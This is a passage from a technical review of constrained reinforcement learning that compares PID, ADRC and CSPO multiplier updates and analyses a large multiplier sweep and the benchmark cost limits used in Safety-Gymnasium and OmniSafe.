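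### Why cost and multiplier swing out of phase

A feedback controller adjusts an input to hold a measured quantity at a target, as a thermostat adjusts heating to hold a temperature. In constrained training, the measured quantity is the cost, the target is the cost limit and the input is the multiplier. Engineers would call the ordinary update integral control because, apart from resets at zero, it makes the multiplier a running total of past differences between the cost and the limit, scaled by the learning rate.

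The multiplier keeps growing as long as cost is above the limit, even when cost is already falling, so it peaks just as cost gets back to the limit. The penalty is then at its strongest, and cost keeps falling below the limit. The multiplier shrinks until cost climbs back to the limit, and by then the penalty is too weak to stop it there. Each peak in the multiplier comes a quarter of a cycle after a peak in cost. Stooke and colleagues plotted this lag for DoggoButton1, the level 1 Button task with the Doggo robot, at a cost limit of 200.

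A simple model gives the same behaviour. Let $e$ be the excess cost and $m$ the difference between the multiplier and the value that would hold cost steady. Suppose that cost falls at a rate of $b$ for each unit of $m$, and that the multiplier has learning rate $K_I$. Then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -b\,m, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = K_I\,e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -b K_I\, e.$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction. Its period is $2\pi/\sqrt{bK_I}$, so raising the learning rate 100 times makes the cycle 10 times shorter. It also makes the swings in cost 10 times smaller, if training starts with cost at the limit and the multiplier off by the same amount in both cases. Real training usually has some friction. Stooke and colleagues built on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the friction depends on the curvature of return and cost with respect to the policy's parameters.

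### The PID update

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. The proportional term depends on the current excess, and the derivative term on how much cost has just risen. If $J_k$ is the cost of batch $k$ and $d$ the limit, the update is

$$I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + J_k - d),$$

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P (J_k - d) + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_k - J_{k-1})\bigr).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary multiplier update. The derivative term is zero when cost falls, so it doesn't slow a return to the limit.

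Suppose that the limit is 25, the previous cost was 25 and the running total is 20. The gains are $K_P = 0.02$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0.03$. Cost then rises and falls over six batches:

| Cost | Running total | Integral term | Proportional term | Derivative term | PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 40 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.95 |
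| 30 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 65 | 0.65 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 55 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.35 |

The integral term alone is the ordinary multiplier. It peaks two batches after cost does, and it is higher at a cost of 15 than it was at a cost of 45. The PID multiplier peaks with cost and then drops quickly. In a real run the two multipliers would lead to different costs, but the table uses the same costs for both to make them comparable.

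In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction:

$$\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -bK_P\,\frac{de}{dt} - bK_I\,e.$$

The integral term is still necessary because without it, the multiplier would be zero whenever cost was at the limit. For example, if holding cost steady takes a multiplier of 0.5 and $K_P$ is 0.02, cost would settle 25 above the limit.

Once cost settles at the limit, the proportional and derivative terms are zero and the multiplier equals the integral term. PID control therefore has the same resting point as the ordinary rule. It can't raise the true frontier, so if it improves final return at the same cost, the policy must have ended up closer to that frontier.

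Damping also can't help a learner that, like the warehouse robot, always jumps to the best deterministic policy. A network trained in small gradient steps can settle on a mixture of routes, because at the right multiplier the gradient doesn't push it in either direction.

### What the Doggo experiments found

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO, using a network with memory and batches of about 13,000 steps. They smoothed the proportional and derivative signals because cost estimates from single batches are noisy, and they tuned the gains by hand.

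Stooke and colleagues trained on DoggoButton1 with cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, which are two to eight times the 25 that Ray and colleagues used. With $K_I = 0.01$ and no proportional term, both cost and return oscillated. Setting $K_P$ to 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits and kept returns good. Stooke and colleagues plotted individual runs and did not report final returns as numbers, so the experiment provides little evidence about the slope of the frontier or about reliability across seeds.

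Experiments on DoggoGoal2, the heavily cluttered Goal task, kept the limit at 50 and varied the multiplier's learning rate, $K_I$, over several orders of magnitude, with four runs per setting. Under integral control alone, raising $K_I$ made the oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared, as the spring model predicts, but the highest values also lowered the return. With $K_P$ at 0.25 or 1, most of the oscillation was indistinguishable from noise once $K_I$ was above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high as long as $K_I$ was below 0.1, which leaves a roughly thousandfold range of usable values. The proportional term also reduced violations on PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1, except at the highest values of $K_I$, where the integral term dominated.

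They then plotted final return against the violations summed over training,

$$\sum_k \max(0,\; J_k - d),$$

and called the outer edge of the points a Pareto frontier. Each point is the average for one value of $K_I$. Adding the proportional term produced points with high return and few violations that the ordinary rule didn't reach at any learning rate.

This plot compares training settings at one cost limit and is easy to confuse with the return–cost frontier. Suppose two runs end with the same policy, whose cost exactly meets the limit of 50. One stayed within the limit throughout, while the other spent 100 batches at a cost of 150. Their violation totals are 0 and 10,000, so they are far apart on this plot but share a point on the frontier. The plot can't show how much return would be lost by lowering the limit to 40, because no runs were trained with that limit.

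Very fast multipliers kept cost under control but ended with lower returns than well-damped ones. The robot, arena and cost limit were the same, so the lost return probably comes from the learner rather than the task.

Stooke and colleagues looked for the cause on DoggoButton1 at a limit of 200. Under the ordinary rule with $K_I = 0.1$, an excess of 50 adds 5 to the multiplier, which can raise the weight on cost, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, from 0 to 0.83 in a single update. With $K_I = 0.001$, the same excess raises it only to about 0.05. In the run with $K_I = 0.1$, the weight swung between its extremes during the first 500 updates, and the agent learned almost nothing about reward when the weight was high and almost nothing about safety when it was low. With $K_I = 0.001$ and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn about reward in every update.

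The derivative term mainly affected how cost approached the limit. In one test on PointGoal1, where the limit rose from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps, the derivative term made cost climb more gradually towards the new limit and reduced the overshoot. A more gradual climb would give someone monitoring a learning robot more time to intervene.

### When the units of reward change

The right multiplier grows in proportion to the rewards, as it did in the warehouse example when the rewards doubled. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the controller needs gains 10 times larger to behave as before. A multiplier learning rate that suits one task can therefore be too low or too high for another because their rewards use different units.

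To remove this dependence, Stooke and colleagues multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths:

$$\beta = \frac{\lVert \nabla J_R \rVert}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert}, \qquad \text{update direction} = \frac{\nabla J_R - \lambda \beta\, \nabla J_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

Multiplying the rewards by 10 also multiplies $\beta$ by 10, so $\lambda$ can stay the same. At $\lambda = 1$ the reward and cost gradients have equal influence. The multiplier should also settle there if the limit binds, because the reward gradient at the constrained optimum equals the cost gradient times the slope of the frontier, and $\beta$ is then equal to that slope. In such a run, the marginal reward lost per unit reduction in the cost limit is therefore given by $\lambda\beta$ instead of $\lambda$.

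The experiments used PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the method's scaling, the learning curves differed greatly. With rewards multiplied by 10, training behaved as if the gains were 10 times smaller, and the multiplier had not reached its final value by the end of training. With the method's scaling, the curves for all three reward scales were nearly identical.

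### Adapting the policy's learning rate

Fixing the multiplier prevents it from oscillating with cost, but the policy can still exceed the cost limit if its learning rate doesn't suit the multiplier. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated car with PPO at fixed multipliers of 1 and 5, with a cost limit of 10 and five runs per setting. At a multiplier of 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left cost above the limit. At a multiplier of 5, the lower rate worked better.

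Their explanation is that the penalised objective can curve more sharply as the multiplier grows. If $L_R$ and $L_C$ bound how fast the reward and cost gradients can change, the corresponding bound for the penalised objective is $L(\lambda) = L_R + \lambda L_C$. A step that works at a small multiplier can therefore be too long at a large one. Chen and colleagues derived two learning rates that minimise bounds on the resulting error, one proportional to $1/L(\lambda)$ and the other to $1/L(\lambda)^2$. If both constants are 1, raising the multiplier from 1 to 5 divides the first rate by 3 and the second by 9. They acknowledge that the derivation assumes a strongly convex objective, which reinforcement learning generally doesn't have.

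The practical version combines these rates with a PID multiplier. In four environments, with Lagrangian versions of PPO and DDPG, it matched or outperformed constant learning rates and trained more stably. The fixed-multiplier test is more informative here because it shows that the policy's learning rate can change the final policy as well as how smoothly training proceeds.

### Disturbance rejection

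Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replaced PID with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC estimates the combined effect of everything that changes cost unexpectedly, including noise and changes in the policy, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel it. The resulting formula is a PID rule with an extra gain, which the algorithm sets based on how sharply cost has been changing.

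ADRC also replaces the fixed target with one that starts at the current cost and moves gradually towards the limit. If cost starts at 125 and is not changing, the limit is 25 and the rate is 0.1, the target is about 99 after 10 updates and 29 after 50. This avoids an abrupt correction at the start of training but allows some early violations.

Zhang and colleagues state only one cost limit, 25. In one set of tests, they trained PPO on four tasks with five seeds each. On RacecarGoal, which uses a more agile wheeled robot, 81% of training episodes exceeded the limit with the ordinary multiplier, 72% with PID and 47% with ADRC. Across the four tasks, ADRC reduced the share of violating episodes by 33% to 60% compared with PID. PID had more violating episodes than the ordinary multiplier on two tasks. Even with ADRC, average cost over training exceeded the limit on three tasks.

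The paper's headline reductions are larger, at up to 74% in violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost. These figures match a sensitivity table in which ADRC with PPO has a violation rate of 20.43% on RacecarGoal. However, a fuller table in the appendix lists the same result for ADRC with TRPO on CarPush. The headline figures may therefore compare different algorithms on different tasks, so the five-seed averages are safer to use.

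Fewer violations can also mean that the agent is more cautious. In the Hopper task, a one-legged robot must move forward without going too fast. With PPO, replacing PID with ADRC lowered the average cost over training from 23.9 to 17.4 and the average return from 1,366 to 1,156. With TRPO, the average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0 and the average return from 1,448 to 1,081. Moving to a more cautious point on the same trade-off curve would produce similar results.

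The final policies are better evidence that ADRC can improve the end point. With PPO on Hopper, the PID policy had a return of 1,466 and a cost of 48.2, while the ADRC policy had a return of 1,520 and a cost of 8.2. ADRC also had higher return and lower cost with TRPO on both Hopper and Swimmer, a second speed-limited task. With PPO on Swimmer, its cost was lower, but its return was also slightly lower. Zhang and colleagues don't report the spread across seeds for these final policies. The PID policy with TRPO on Hopper ended with a return of 1,038, far below its average over training, so the comparison may be noisy.

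### Corrections that depend on the slope of the cost

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, kept the ordinary multiplier and added a correction that applies only above the limit. Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, uses the effective multiplier

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_C \rVert^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The correction works like a proportional term whose gain depends on how sensitive cost is to the policy's parameters. With an excess of 10 and $\alpha = 0.3$, it adds 0.12 when the cost gradient has length 5 but only 0.0075 when the length is 20. A steep cost needs only a small push, and a larger one could overshoot. Because the correction vanishes at or below the limit, the constrained optimum stays the same.

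Belouadah and colleagues trained on nine tasks for 10 million steps, with five seeds and a limit of 25. After a violation, CSPO got back under the limit faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PID on every task. On PointGoal, for example, recovery took an average of 3.1 epochs of 20,000 steps each, against 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PID. However, CSPO sometimes had more violations. On PointButton, it averaged 104, against 83 for PPO-Lagrangian.

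The returns and costs below are from near the end of training. Each is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | CSPO return (cost) | PPO-Lagrangian return (cost) | PID return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
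| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Swimmer | 91.4 (4.8) | 64.3 (30.5) | 67.1 (24.7) |
| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |

CSPO clearly improved the final result on Hopper. It earned a return of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1. The true frontier never falls as the cost limit loosens, so a return of at least about 1,692 must also be possible at PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 22.6. PPO-Lagrangian earned 607, so the learner missed at least 64% of the achievable return. On the other eight tasks, the 95% intervals for the two methods' returns overlap. With five seeds, this doesn't rule out a difference, but the evidence that CSPO recovers faster is stronger than the evidence that it earns higher final returns.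 CSPO also used a different $\alpha$ for navigation than for locomotion tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

PID recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. Its returns were higher on all five locomotion tasks but much lower on the four navigation tasks. On PointGoal, its return was 6.4, compared with 23.8 for CSPO at about the same cost. The low navigation returns are surprising because Stooke and colleagues had found that a proportional term kept returns high. The choice of gains or the implementation may be responsible. Zhang and colleagues also found that PID was sensitive to its settings. On CarPush, lowering the derivative gain from 0.01 to 0.001 raised average cost from 35 to 121.

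Belouadah and colleagues also varied the multiplier's learning rate. For CSPO this mostly changed the early part of training, while PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated more and its results depended more on the rate. They tried other cost limits only on PointGoal, where CSPO adapted to stricter limits and quickly returned to feasibility. They plotted those runs for CSPO alone, so its advantage over the other methods at limits other than 25 remains untested.

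## The 2,480-run sweep: measured frontiers for eight tasks

Most of the experiments so far used a single cost limit, usually 25, so each gives one point on a trade-off curve. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues at Leiden University measured whole curves in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained PPO with many fixed multipliers and compared the results with those of learned multipliers.

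Spoor and colleagues posted the first version of the study in October 2025. It covered four navigation tasks at a cost limit of 25 and plotted return and cost against the multiplier. Learned multipliers matched the best fixed multiplier on two tasks and beat it on the other two. In March 2026 they posted a revision under a new title, with eight tasks, two limits per task and plots of return directly against cost. These plots show the slope of the frontier, and learned multipliers look weaker in the wider tests.

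### The design

The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. Four are level 1 navigation tasks with the Point robot: Circle, Goal, Button and Push. In the other four, a simulated Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah or Ant must run forward as fast as possible while staying within a speed limit.

For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. They ran ten seeds per multiplier, each for 35 million steps. They then averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training, smoothed the results and drew a curve through them.

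They then chose two cost limits per task, 25 and 10 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the speed-limited tasks. At each limit they tested three methods: the ordinary multiplier update, PID control, and a fixed multiplier taken from the point where the smoothed cost curve crosses the limit. This brought the total to 31 settings per task, or 2,480 runs across eight tasks and ten seeds. Each run took about 23 hours of processor time, and the full sweep took roughly 57,000 hours, which may be why such sweeps are rare.

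### Three shapes

On PointCircle1, return rises steeply with cost up to a cost of about 20 and only slightly after that, so tightening the limit to about 20 makes the robot safer with little loss of return. On PointButton1 the slope is roughly constant, so there is no obvious place to put the limit. Hopper's curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to about 300, and then steep again.

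Spoor and colleagues argue that how restrictive a limit is depends on the slope at that limit, not on the limit's value alone. This is right within a task, but between tasks the slope also depends on the units of reward. They describe the speed-limited tasks as more restrictive because their slopes are generally steeper, while acknowledging that differences in scale explain the steepness. Between two of the study's averages on Walker2d, return rises from 2,669 at a cost of 3.0 to 3,128 at a cost of 22.6. That is a slope of 23 units of return per unit of cost, or 0.7% of the higher return. For the learned multiplier on PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 loses only 1.1 units of return per unit of cost, but that is 4.7% of the return, so the navigation limit is more restrictive in relative terms.

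### What a tighter limit did to learned multipliers

The returns below come from the ordinary multiplier update.

| Task | Limits | Return at looser limit | Return at tighter limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 25 and 10 | 22.83 | 6.62 | −71% |
| PointButton1 | 25 and 10 | 5.59 | 0.47 | −92% |
| PointPush1 | 25 and 10 | 4.38 | 0.59 | −87% |
| Hopper | 400 and 25 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 0% |
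| Walker2d | 400 and 25 | 3,400 | 3,128 | −8% |
| HalfCheetah | 400 and 25 | 2,940 | 2,746 | −7% |
| Ant | 400 and 25 | 2,727 | 3,387 | +24% |

On PointCircle1, return hardly changed between cost limits of 25 and 10, even though the curve from the fixed multipliers is steep below 20. Either most of the drop happens below a cost of 10, or the learned multiplier produced better policies at tight limits than the fixed ones did.

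The losses on the other three navigation tasks are too large to be explained by the tasks alone. As with Doggo, a robot can meet a tighter limit by staying still in some episodes. If it follows the best policy for a limit of 25 in two out of five episodes and stays still in the rest, its average cost is at most 10 and it keeps 40% of the return. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 therefore reduces the return on the true frontier by at most 60%. The measured losses were 71%, 87% and 92%, so the agents trained at a limit of 10 fell further short of the frontier than those trained at 25.

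The argument is weaker for PointButton1, because its gremlins move, and for PointGoal1. None of the three methods met the limit of 25 on PointGoal1, so the return of 22.83 came with a cost above 25. Parking would still beat the measured return of 6.62 on that task if the cost was below about 34.

Ant agents trained with a limit of 400 earned 660 less return than those trained with a limit of 25. Loosening a limit can't reduce the best achievable return, so the whole difference is due to the learner.

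### Return missed at loose limits

The small losses on the speed-limited tasks may understate how much a tight speed limit reduces return. With fixed multipliers, return fell by 35% on Hopper, 38% on Walker2d and 30% on HalfCheetah between the settings for limits of 400 and 25. On Ant it fell from 4,023 to −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 at the tighter limit. These drops exaggerate the effect of a limit of 25, because the multipliers chosen for it produced costs of only 0.5 to 6.3. But they also show that much higher returns were available at the looser limit.

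The two methods are hard to compare at a limit of 400 because their costs differ. Mixing can make the costs equal, since an agent can choose at random between trained networks before each episode, as the warehouse robot chose between routes. Each mixture below combines the fixed-multiplier agents for a limit of 400 with the learned-multiplier agents for a limit of 25, in proportions that match the cost of the learned-multiplier agents for 400. HalfCheetah needs no mixing because the fixed-multiplier agents already had a higher return and a lower cost than the learned-multiplier agents.

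| Task | Learned multiplier: return (cost) | Fixed multiplier: return (cost) | Mixture at the learned multiplier's cost | Return missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,683 (358) | 1,980 (429) | 1,927 | 13% |
| Walker2d | 3,400 (382) | 4,334 (410) | 4,245 | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 (315) | 4,089 (284) | 4,089 | 28% |
| Ant | 2,727 (323) | 4,023 (506) | 3,780 | 28% |

The fixed-multiplier results vary a great deal between seeds. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation of the return is 1,972, so ten new seeds might have a much lower average. That wouldn't affect the conclusion about the frontier, because the ten networks that produced the original average have already been trained, and the frontier must be at least as high as a mixture of them.

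If the best mixtures of the reported averages replace the learned-multiplier results at both limits, tightening the limit from 400 to 25 lowers the return by 14% on Hopper, 27% on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 13% on Ant. These returns are lower bounds on the frontier, so the true losses could be larger or smaller. Still, the nearly flat result for learned multipliers seems to come largely from poor training at the loose limit.

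One possible cause is the multiplier's starting value. Learned multipliers began at 1.0, while the fixed multipliers for a limit of 400 were between 0.07 and 0.79. The penalty in the first part of training was therefore heavier than the limit required, and the policies may have converged on slower ways of running. No experiment in the study varies the starting value, so this is a guess.

### How reliably the agents met the limit

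With the ordinary update, average cost on the speed-limited tasks was close to the limit of 25: 24.5 on Hopper, 22.6 on Walker2d, 22.3 on HalfCheetah and 27.8 on Ant. Individual runs were less reliable. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation across seeds was 15.1, so if costs were normally distributed, about 43% of runs would exceed the limit even though the average is below it.

Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the average cost would have to be about 17 on Hopper and about 6 on HalfCheetah for nine runs in ten to stay below 25. On a steep part of the frontier, such a margin could sacrifice a lot of reward, and the spread across runs might change with the limit. Training several agents and keeping one that passes a test would often sacrifice less.

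Among the methods whose average cost met the limit, the ordinary update had the highest return in four of the eight comparisons on speed-limited tasks, PID in three and the fixed multiplier in one. The best method for a task often changed with the cost limit. On Hopper, it was the ordinary update at a limit of 25 and PID at a limit of 400.

PID's worst violation was on PointGoal1, where it ended with an average cost of 27.47 against a limit of 10. Its settings probably explain this. Spoor and colleagues used one configuration for every task, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term. The fixed multiplier for this task and limit was 4.67. For the integral term to raise PID's multiplier from 1.0 to 4.67, the excess cost summed over all updates must reach 36,700. A run has 1,750 updates, one every 20,000 steps, so cost would have to exceed the limit by an average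 of 21 throughout training. The final excess was 17.47, so the multiplier may have risen too slowly to reach the required value.

The proportional term was too weak to help, since an excess of 50 adds only 0.005 to the multiplier. When Stooke and colleagues tested their gradient scaling on PointGoal1, they used a proportional gain of 0.1 and an integral gain of 0.001, which are 1,000 and 10 times larger, respectively. Spoor and colleagues describe their configuration as the most common in practice and acknowledge that they didn't explore others. Their results are a good reason not to use the same gains everywhere, but weak evidence against PID control itself.

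### Testing the measured curves

Hopper's second steep stretch, above a cost of 300, can't be a feature of the task, because a concave frontier never gets steeper as the allowed cost grows. More likely, the flat middle section is too low, since an agent that chose between policies from the two ends of that section would earn more reward than the agents in the middle did. Spoor and colleagues instead interpret the steep stretch as a region where the constraint becomes restrictive again.

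The concavity argument assumes that an agent can choose between networks, but a single network with bell-shaped action probabilities can't always imitate such a mixture. The best curve for single networks of this kind might therefore not be concave, even with perfect training. This would partly justify the measured shape, but the lost return would still come from the type of policy rather than the task.

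Averaging over seeds also lowers a measured curve. Suppose a warehouse robot learns the detour in half the seeds, with cost 0 and return 3, and the shortcut in the other half, with cost 50 and return 10. The average is cost 25 and return 6.5, although a return of 8.33 is possible at that cost. The more the seeds differ in cost, the further the average can fall below a concave frontier. At the loose limit, the fixed-multiplier costs had standard deviations of 199 on Hopper, 319 on Walker2d, 428 on HalfCheetah and 296 on Ant, so this effect could be substantial.

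Smoothing adds a smaller error. On short stretches of the PointPush1 and Hopper curves, return falls slightly as cost rises, which never happens on a true frontier. Spoor and colleagues attribute these drops to smoothing and the large spread across seeds.

Spoor and colleagues repeated the PointCircle1 sweep with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, using 15 multipliers and five seeds. SAC's curve had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved a better trade-off. This small extra experiment is the most direct evidence that the curves depend on the learner. Since the task was the same, at least one of the curves must be below the frontier. Spoor and colleagues call these results preliminary and take them to mean that different algorithms have different constraint geometries. A clearer description is that the task has one frontier and the two algorithms fall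 short of it by different amounts.

This also weakens their claim that a steep slope reflects the safety requirement and not the difficulty of learning. The claim is true of the real frontier, but a measured curve can be steep either because the task allows little reward at low cost or because PPO learns badly under a heavy penalty. The parking argument shows that the second cause affects the curves for some navigation tasks.

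Two smaller sweeps have similar problems. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, tested four limits on motor power, from 4.32 to 144, with three seeds each. CPO earned less reward at the two strictest limits than at the two loosest. CUP (constrained update projection), another constrained algorithm, played least accurately at the loosest limit. Accuracy isn't the same as reward, so this doesn't prove a training failure, but there is no obvious reason a looser limit should make good playing harder. Both algorithms exceeded the strictest limit.

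In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a variant of PPO-Lagrangian learned a racing task at different cost limits and exceeded all of them. At limits of 15 and 25, its average costs near the end of training were 42.5 and 43.8, and its return was 63.8 both times. The agents hardly changed their behaviour, so plotting return against the limit would misleadingly suggest that a stricter limit doesn't reduce return. Spoor and colleagues avoid this mistake by plotting the cost agents actually incurred.

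### Why the swept multiplier is not the slope

In theory, the multiplier at a frontier point is the slope there, so a sweep over multipliers should also measure the frontier's slope. This sweep doesn't, because all its runs used the gradient scaling from Stooke and colleagues, under which a learned multiplier should settle at 1 whatever the slope. Spoor and colleagues don't state the consequence for a sweep of fixed multipliers, but it follows from the formula they used.

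With $g_R$ and $g_C$ for the gradients of return and cost, and $\beta = \lVert g_R\rVert / \lVert g_C\rVert$ as before, the update direction is

$$\frac{g_R - \lambda\beta\, g_C}{1+\lambda} = \frac{\lVert g_R\rVert}{1+\lambda}\left(\frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R\rVert} - \lambda\,\frac{g_C}{\lVert g_C\rVert}\right).$$

The bracket is a unit vector minus $\lambda$ times another unit vector. If neither gradient is zero, the two terms can cancel only when $\lambda = 1$ and the gradients point the same way. At a smooth point between the two ends of the frontier, the gradients point the same way, because otherwise a small step could raise return without raising cost. The bracket is then $(1-\lambda)$ times their shared direction.

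With exact gradients, a policy at such a point therefore moves towards higher return and cost if $\lambda$ is below 1, and towards lower return and cost if $\lambda$ is above 1. At exactly 1 it stays where it is, whatever the slope, because $\beta$ changes to match the slope. For example, if the slope is 0.25 and the gradient lengths are 2 for return and 8 for cost, $\beta$ is 0.25. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the net push is then $(2 - 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 8)/1.5 = 0.67$ towards higher cost, and at $\lambda = 2$ it is 0.67 towards lower cost.

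A sweep with exact gradients and unlimited training would thus find the two ends of the frontier, plus an arbitrary point in between at $\lambda = 1$. The measured curves are much smoother than this. Gradient noise is a likely reason. A gradient estimated from a batch of episodes is usually longer than the true gradient, because the noise adds length. If the noise has typical lengths $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$, and $q$ is the slope of the frontier, the average update is zero at roughly

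$$\lambda \approx q\,\sqrt{\frac{\lVert g_C\rVert^2 + \sigma_C^2}{q^2\lVert g_C\rVert^2 + \sigma_R^2}}.$$

This assumes $\beta$ is steady from batch to batch, which is reasonable because Spoor and colleagues smoothed it. Without noise, the formula gives $\lambda = 1$. When noise dominates, it gives $\lambda \approx q\,\sigma_C/\sigma_R$, which is proportional to the slope. With a cost gradient of length 8 and noise of length 10 in both gradients, a slope of 0.25 corresponds to $\lambda = 0.31$ and a slope of 1/15 to $\lambda = 0.085$. Noise therefore restores a link between the multiplier and the slope, but the conversion factor depends on the task, the batch size and the stage of training. Stopping runs before the policy has finished drifting would also smooth the curve.

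The study's fixed multipliers fit a blurred switch near 1. For a limit of 25 they ranged from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1, so the exact-gradient result doesn't strictly hold. But on three of the speed-limited tasks, tightening the limit from 400 to 25 took only a rough doubling of the multiplier, from 0.53 to 1.19 on Walker2d, from 0.79 to 1.7 on HalfCheetah and from 0.61 to 1.28 on Ant.

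The scaling may also explain why fixed-multiplier runs ended with such different costs. Near $\lambda = 1$, only noise determines where on the frontier a policy ends up, so small differences between seeds can make its cost much higher or lower. A learned multiplier moves cost back toward the limit whenever it drifts away. On Walker2d with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of cost was 319 with a fixed multiplier and 59 with the ordinary update.

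Even so, the plots of return against cost remain valid, since every point on them shows how agents actually behaved. The plots against the multiplier, which Spoor and colleagues offer as practical guidance for choosing one, are of more limited use. Someone who trains without the scaling, or with a different batch size, may need quite different values.

### The recommended limits

Spoor and colleagues recommend evaluating Lagrangian algorithms at several limits, because one limit gives only one point on the curve. For each task, they chose at least one limit where their measured curve is steep and one where it is flatter.

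| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 5, 400 |
| Ant | 5, 400 |

The customary limit of 25 isn't on the list for any task. Testing at several limits is good advice because it would have exposed the problem with Ant immediately. The exact values are less certain, since they rest on PPO's measured slopes. Hopper's third limit, for instance, lies in the second steep stretch, which a true frontier can't have. Of these limits, Spoor and colleagues tested learned multipliers only at 10 on PointPush1 and 400 on the four speed-limited tasks. They have not yet reported how learned multipliers perform at the limit of 5, where they expect the speed limit to reduce reward the most.

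## OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium: whether one cost limit means the same across tasks and code

Ray and colleagues applied a cost limit of 25 to every Safety Gym task in 2019. Newer benchmarks have kept that number while changing the robots, tasks and code. Their published tables overlap, so we can compare the same algorithm on the same task in different code. Even on a single task, PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's return at a limit of 25 ranges from about 12 to about 23 across these tables.

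### The tasks and the libraries

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds and enlarges Safety Gym, which depended on mujoco-py, an interface to its physics simulator that lost support after 2021. The new suite keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots and adds a racing car and a four-legged Ant. In its Circle task, the robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle but incurs a cost when it crosses walls that cut off the sides. In the Velocity tasks, each step above the speed limit incurs a cost of 1. Other tasks involve several agents that share one body, robots that see only camera images, and a pair of robotic hands.

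Ji, Zhang and colleagues also adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating excessively. A cost of 25 on PointGoal1 in 2023 therefore comes from a slightly different robot than it did in 2019.

The suite came with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms. The same group at Peking University built a larger library, OmniSafe, and offered it as a replacement for OpenAI's unmaintained 2019 code (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). OmniSafe also covers methods that learn from stored data or from a predictive model of the environment.

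### What a limit of 25 asks of each task

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a results page in the library's documentation, gives return and cost for 14 tasks after 10 million training steps, all at a cost limit of 25. The table below compares PPO-Lagrangian with unconstrained PPO.

| Task | PPO's cost | Cut needed to reach 25 | Share of PPO's return that PPO-Lagrangian kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 56 | 55% | 51% |
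| PointButton1 | 152 | 84% | 17% |
| PointGoal2 | 159 | 84% | 8% |
| CarButton1 | 374 | 93% | 2% |
| HalfCheetah | 919 | 97% | 43% |
| Ant | 958 | 97% | 55% |

The limit requires the largest cost cuts on the two speed-limited tasks, yet PPO-Lagrangian kept about half of the return there. A running robot can remove nearly all of its cost by slowing to just below the speed limit, while a robot that has to press buttons among moving obstacles has no similarly easy way to reduce its cost.

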